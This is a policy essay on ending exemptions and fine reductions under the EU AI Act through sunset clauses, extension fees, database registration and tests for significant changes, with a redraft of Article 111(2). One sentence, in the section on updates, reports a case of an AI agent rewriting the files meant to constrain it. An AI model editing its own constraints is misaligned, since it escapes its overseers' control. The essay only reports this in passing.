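### Conditions and fees

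The EU's medical device rules gave extra time only to makers that had applied for a new certificate by May 2024. A vendor of hiring software has nobody to apply to, so it could instead qualify by filing its technical documentation, its risk-management plan and the results of a first bias test with the national authority a year before the end date. This means more paperwork for small firms and more work for the authorities' staff. A vendor may also file thin documents just to qualify, so someone has to be able to reject them.

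Charging a fee for each extension makes it expensive to delay compliance, provided nobody can waive the fee. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing an AI system or model into compliance. If compliance costs that much, three one-year extensions at €150,000 each would cost more than complying. The same fee could ruin a small vendor, so a share of the product's sales is fairer than a flat sum. Fees also give the government a reason to grant extensions, so the money should go to a body that has no say in the decision.

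Disclosure can replace the fee or accompany it. The law could require a vendor that wants another year of the privilege to publish how many people its system scored and how the results differed between men and women. Opponents could use this evidence in the next decision. The people a privilege harms are scattered and usually lack such evidence. Companies may object that the information is a trade secret.

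### Steps and public lists

A legislature can phase out an exemption from a conformity assessment by introducing the waived duties one at a time, since it can't cut the exemption by a fifth. Registration and incident reporting could begin at once, technical documentation a year later, human oversight after two years and the full assessment at the end. The first steps must be large, unlike the EU's early cuts in free carbon allowances. Adding dates also gives companies more to plan for and more occasions to lobby.

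Nobody knows how many systems Article 111 exempts, partly because there is no register of them. If a provider considers its system not to be high-risk even though it has a listed use, it must enter the system in an EU database, which the European Union calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The provider of an exempt system, which is high-risk by definition, appears to have no such duty. If each exempt system had a public entry with its version, date of first sale and the date its exemption ends, rejected job applicants could find out which protections they lack. Competitors could see who has an advantage over them, and some might oppose an extension. The entries would cost little, since the database is required anyway, but vendors might lose customers who don't want an exempt product.

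### Old models and old systems

An exemption that applies only while an AI model stays unchanged may lapse without a set end date, because providers retire and alter their models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models decide on investments in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year after the first tests in September 2025, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the test. They still offered the fourth under its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and broke that promise in both cases that Facchini could check.

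A system that runs on its own copy of a model can stay the same much longer. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in 2027 may not change it until 2037, so end dates matter more for systems than for models.

Many vendors build their systems on models they rent. Suppose an exempt hiring system depends on a rented model, and the model's developer retires it with three months' notice. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, the vendor has three months to comply with rules its competitors had years to prepare for. If it doesn't count, the system stays exempt even though the model that ranked the applicants has been replaced. The Act doesn't settle which reading is right. A drafter could count the replacement as a significant change but give the vendor a year to comply.

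### Early versions and endless updates

Because one early sale is enough for the exemption, a company can sell a basic version to a friendly customer before the cut-off and add the useful parts later. Requiring several unrelated customers by the cut-off would make this harder, but it would hurt a small vendor with one real customer. A drafter could also limit the exemption to customers who already had the system, but this would stop all new sales.

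Small updates are harder to deal with. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), which compares the Act with how engineers build systems on language models, lists several changes that alter a system's behaviour without changing the model. These include new instructions, a rebuilt document index and a small add-on trained for one task. None of them clearly counts as a substantial modification. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) adds the case of an AI agent that rewrites the files meant to constrain it, which may be a substantial modification that nobody at the company decided on.

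*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Hacker and Holweg proposed sorting changes by technique, with heavier retraining counted as substantial and new instructions or light retraining as insubstantial. Authorities could apply such a list easily, but companies could choose their techniques to suit it. Yew and colleagues describe how, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

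A test based on results is harder to evade. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that a system remains the same only if it keeps its function, the standards it is meant to meet (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them. In Ferrario's example, a hospital triage system becomes a different system when its provider adds new fairness constraints and explanations, unless the provider planned for these changes in advance. Applied to legacy systems, this test would penalise a vendor for making its product fairer, so a drafter should expressly allow corrections of bias.

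An authority could put 1,000 test CVs through a hiring system on the cut-off date, keep the results, and run the same CVs again after later updates. If more than, say, 5% of the shortlisting decisions differed from the originals, the change would count as significant. Because each comparison is with the original results, the test would also catch a large change made through many small updates. The authority should keep the CVs secret, or the vendor could tune the system to reproduce its old decisions.

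Who bears the burden of proof also matters. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools used to build aircraft systems. When a tool changes, the company seeking certification, not the certifier, has to show that the change does not affect the certified result.

For general-purpose models, the simplest fix is to extend the Commission's one-third rule to the original provider. The rule now covers only companies that modify somebody else's model. If it counted all modifications together, the provider could not label new models as updates indefinitely.

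### Ending on an event

A fixed end date suits a privilege meant to give companies time. If the privilege exists because a standard is missing or the risk is low, it makes more sense to end it when the standard appears or the risk grows.

| Event | Who can influence it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of standards | Standards bodies and the Commission | May come years late |
| Computing power above a threshold | The company | The company can stay just below it, or build an equally capable model with less |
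| A dangerous capability | The company and whoever runs the tests | No agreed tests; the company may avoid testing |
| A serious incident | The company | Gives the company a reason to hide incidents |
| Retirement of the underlying model | The model's developer | Little notice for the vendor |

Any of these events might never happen, so the privilege should end on the event or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. A fixed date matters less for a restriction that depends on an event. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that countries relax an international limit on computing power only when they are prepared for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If they are never prepared, the limit stays, which is the cautious outcome. If an exemption depends on an event that never happens, however, companies stay free of the rules.

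### How early can a government end a privilege?

Letting a privilege end on its published date raises few legal problems. Ending it earlier, or adding an end date where there was none, can give its holders a legal claim.

Hungary's ban on slot machines in amusement arcades took effect in October 2012, eight days after the law passed. A year earlier, the country had raised the monthly tax on each machine fivefold. In its *Judgment in Case C-98/14* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a legislature that revokes licences must offer reasonable compensation or a transition period long enough for the holders to adapt. Several operators later won damages claims against the state, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Szabo Kelemen and Partners Successful for Gambling Operators in Claim for Damages*.

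The British government had more success in 2015, when it removed a tax exemption for renewable electricity with 24 days' notice. Infinis, a large generator, argued that it should have had a full tax year's notice. Estates Gazette's *Infinis Energy Holdings Ltd v HM Treasury and another* explains that the appeal court, applying EU law, rejected the claim because the government had never given a precise assurance that the exemption would last, and a "prudent and circumspect" business would have known that tax rules change.

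A published end date does not necessarily guarantee that a privilege will last until then. In *Plantanol GmbH & Co. KG v Hauptzollamt Darmstadt* (2009), the CJEU considered a German tax exemption for biofuels that the government had replaced with a duty to blend them into ordinary fuel. The court held that a state may in principle withdraw such an exemption before its planned end if a careful business could have foreseen the withdrawal.

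Adding an end date to Article 111(2) would be milder than the Hungarian ban, because vendors could keep selling their systems if they met the same rules as their competitors. With three years' notice, a challenge would probably fail. A vendor's best argument would be recital 39, under which exempt units may stay on sale "without any additional obligations" as long as the design is unchanged. That comes close to a precise assurance, so a drafter should avoid such language.

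In the US, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Under a 1996 law, peanut farmers with a quota could borrow against their crop at $610 a ton, which in effect guaranteed them a minimum price. The rate for other peanuts was $132 in 1997. Congress abolished the quotas in 2002 and paid holders $1,100 a ton over five years. Holders who had leased out their quotas sued, arguing among other things that this was less than the quotas were worth. In *Members of the Peanut Quota Holders Association, Inc. v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit agreed that the quotas were property, since holders could sell them and exclude others, but held that Congress owed no compensation for ending them.

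The court also noted that a statute's wording can prevent a property right from arising. The law on grazing permits, for example, provides that a permit "shall not create any right, title, interest, or estate" in public land. If an AI exemption has similar wording and its holders cannot sell it, it should be safe from this kind of claim.

Disclosure requirements raise a separate problem under the Takings Clause, because the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and xAI appealed. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, advises legislators not to promise secrecy when they condition a benefit on disclosure. An extension of the privilege that a company is free to refuse fits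 this advice well, though some scholars argue that even a voluntary benefit cannot depend on giving up property. LawAI, a research institute, notes that a state may sometimes require companies to disclose trade secrets as a condition of selling in its market.

Federal agencies, unlike Congress, must also consider how people have relied on a privilege before ending it. In 2020 the Supreme Court overturned the Department of Homeland Security's decision to end DACA, a programme that shielded some young immigrants from deportation, partly because the department had not considered participants' reliance on it. The programme had granted protection for only two years at a time and had expressly conferred no rights. The court held that these facts might weaken the reliance argument but did not excuse the department from considering it. An agency that ends an AI exemption should therefore explain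 in writing why its reasons outweigh the holders' reliance.

### Article 111(2) with an end date

This redraft ends the exemption for everyone on the date that already applies to systems for public authorities. The bans in Article 5 apply throughout, as they do now.

| Proposed wording | Reason |
|---|---|
| "This Regulation applies from 2 August 2030 to operators of high-risk AI systems first placed on the market or put into service before 2 December 2027 (listed uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products)." | The exemption ends unless legislators act. Nobody has to work out whether a system is "intended" for public authorities. |
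| "These dates do not change if other dates in this Regulation change." | Postponing the high-risk rules no longer enlarges the exempt class. |
| "Until then, the exemption covers only systems that the provider has entered in the EU database, with a record of the version on sale at the cut-off date." | The public can count the exempt systems, and authorities have a version to compare with later ones. |
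| "From 2 August 2029 it does not cover new customers." | The exemption loses value a year before it ends, and fewer buyers depend on the old version. |
| "It ends early if the system has changed significantly since the cut-off date, counting all changes together. The provider must show that the changes are not significant." | Small updates can't add up unnoticed, and the party with the information has to produce it. |
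| "Corrections of errors, security weaknesses or discriminatory results do not count as changes." | Vendors have no reason to leave a known fault alone. |
| "If another company withdraws a model on which the system depends, the provider has twelve months to comply, but no longer than until 2 August 2030." | A model developer's decision does not shut the vendor down overnight. |
| "The national authority may extend the period once, to 2 August 2031, if the provider filed its technical documentation by 2 August 2029 and pays 5% of the system's yearly EU sales." | Only vendors that have begun to comply get more time. |
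| "Legislators may end the exemption earlier with two years' notice." | Nobody can treat the exemption as a promise. |

The cut-off dates are the ones already in force, now written as calendar dates. An earlier cut-off would fit the exemption's purpose better, but it would take the exemption away from companies that launched products in reliance on the 2026 text. The cut-off also matters less when the exemption has an end date for everyone. The fee can be modest because there is only one extension. It has to cancel the gain from waiting a year, but not the whole cost of complying.

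Under this text, Company A could still sell its 2027 hiring system to 300 employers in 2028. From August 2029, it could not sell the exempt version to new customers, and it would have to comply in August 2030, or in August 2031 at the latest. Its advantage over Company B would last at most three years and eight months. If Company A could not reconstruct how it had chosen its training data, it could disclose and justify the gap, as the Commission already allows for older general-purpose models.

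The word "significantly" remains vague, but a mistake in the vendor's favour would now last a few years instead of indefinitely. The main burden falls on the authorities, which would have to check thousands of database entries and filings if the exemption proved popular, and on vendors of products that nobody has complained about.

### A signatory benefit that shrinks each year

The Commission's guidelines allow lower fines for signatories without saying how much lower or for how long. A replacement could read: "From 2 August 2027 the AI Office may reduce a fine by up to 20% for commitments under the code that a signatory has carried out. The maximum reduction falls by five percentage points a year and reaches zero on 2 August 2031. The maximum that applies is the one in force on the day the breach ended. Over the same period the AI Office will conduct full examinations of a growing share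 of signatories each year, and of all signatories from 2 August 2031, unless a company's disclosures make this unnecessary."

| Year from 2 August | Maximum reduction | Saving on a fine of €1.5 billion | Full examinations among 21 signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | €300 million | 5 |
| 2028 | 15% | €225 million | 9 |
| 2029 | 10% | €150 million | 13 |
| 2030 | 5% | €75 million | 17 |
| 2031 | 0% | Nothing | 21, less those excused |

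The words "carried out" mean that a company gets no reduction for signing alone. The reduction depends on the calendar date, not on when the company signed, so signing an updated code doesn't restart the schedule. The rate depends on the day the breach ended, so the reduction shrinks if a company keeps breaking the rules, but not if the investigation is slow. The last phrase keeps lighter supervision for companies that have been open with the AI Office, and it should also cover companies that never signed.

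Some signatories might leave the code as the benefit shrank, though they would then have to show compliance in another way. The AI Office might also lack the staff for 21 full examinations a year. The Commission could adopt or abandon the schedule quickly because it is only guidance. But EU courts generally expect the Commission to follow its published policy on fines or give reasons for departing from it, so the schedule would still constrain it somewhat. Putting the schedule in the Act would make it harder to abandon but would take longer.

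### Sunsets proposed in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent writing on sunsets in AI law concerns rules, approvals and evidence rather than exemptions. Frazier, for example, wants outside researchers to evaluate AI rules before legislators renew them. If legislators refuse to set end dates, Frazier's second choice is regular review.

A proposal from the UK comes closer to ending privileges. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, proposes sunset clauses for government-approved AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights. A public body would need fresh authorisation to use an approved system for a new purpose. The paper puts British public-sector AI contracts at more than 1,500, worth a reported £3.35 billion. When an approval expired, somebody would have to justify the system again, which the Act does not require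 for exempt systems in private use.

Others want the evidence to expire. Facchini calls for new audits whenever a provider changes its model, and for a version record with every model answer, so that users can tell when an audit is out of date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* recommends that every AI governance document state the conditions under which it stops being valid. Both ideas would help an authority decide whether a product has changed since it was exempted.

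### Objections and replies

Companies often argue that end dates create uncertainty and deter investment. Evidence from AGOA, the American tariff programme for Africa, supports this for short, late renewals. But a vendor that knows in 2027 that its exemption will end in August 2030 can plan for it, perhaps more easily than for an open-ended exemption that critics are trying to repeal. The objection is stronger when the end depends on an event, because companies cannot plan for an unknown date. Lawmakers can meet most of the objection by setting one long term with at most one extension, decided a year before the term ends.

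Companies may also influence the reviews of their own privileges, or the reviews may achieve nothing. Frazier reports that nine US agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of 22 agencies found that they revised, clarified or removed text in 90% of cases, so the outcome depends heavily on who is reviewing. University law centres, which Frazier suggests as evaluators, might be more independent, though some may rely on industry funding. Expiry by default limits the damage, because even after a favourable review, privilege holders still have to win a vote.

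Some vendors will withdraw products instead of complying. An employer can usually buy another hiring system or read the CVs itself, but a hospital may have no substitute for a tool that detects a rare disease. Granting exceptions one at a time to products without a substitute would harm the public less than postponing the date for everyone. If hundreds of vendors are unready at once, officials will face the same pressure as they did over medical devices. They could at least use the documents filed a year earlier to tell whether the vendors or the standards were late.

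Opponents of expiry dates for AI exemptions will probably argue that AI safety rules should expire too. The same reasoning does apply, since a rule written in 2026 may make little sense in 2036. But if a safety rule lapses by accident, there may be nothing to replace it, whereas the general rule applies to everyone once an exemption lapses. Regular review without an end date, Frazier's second choice, therefore suits safety rules better than it suits exemptions. Drafters also need to separate exemptions from safety rules in the text, which Colorado failed to do with its right to cure and the duty to report on it.
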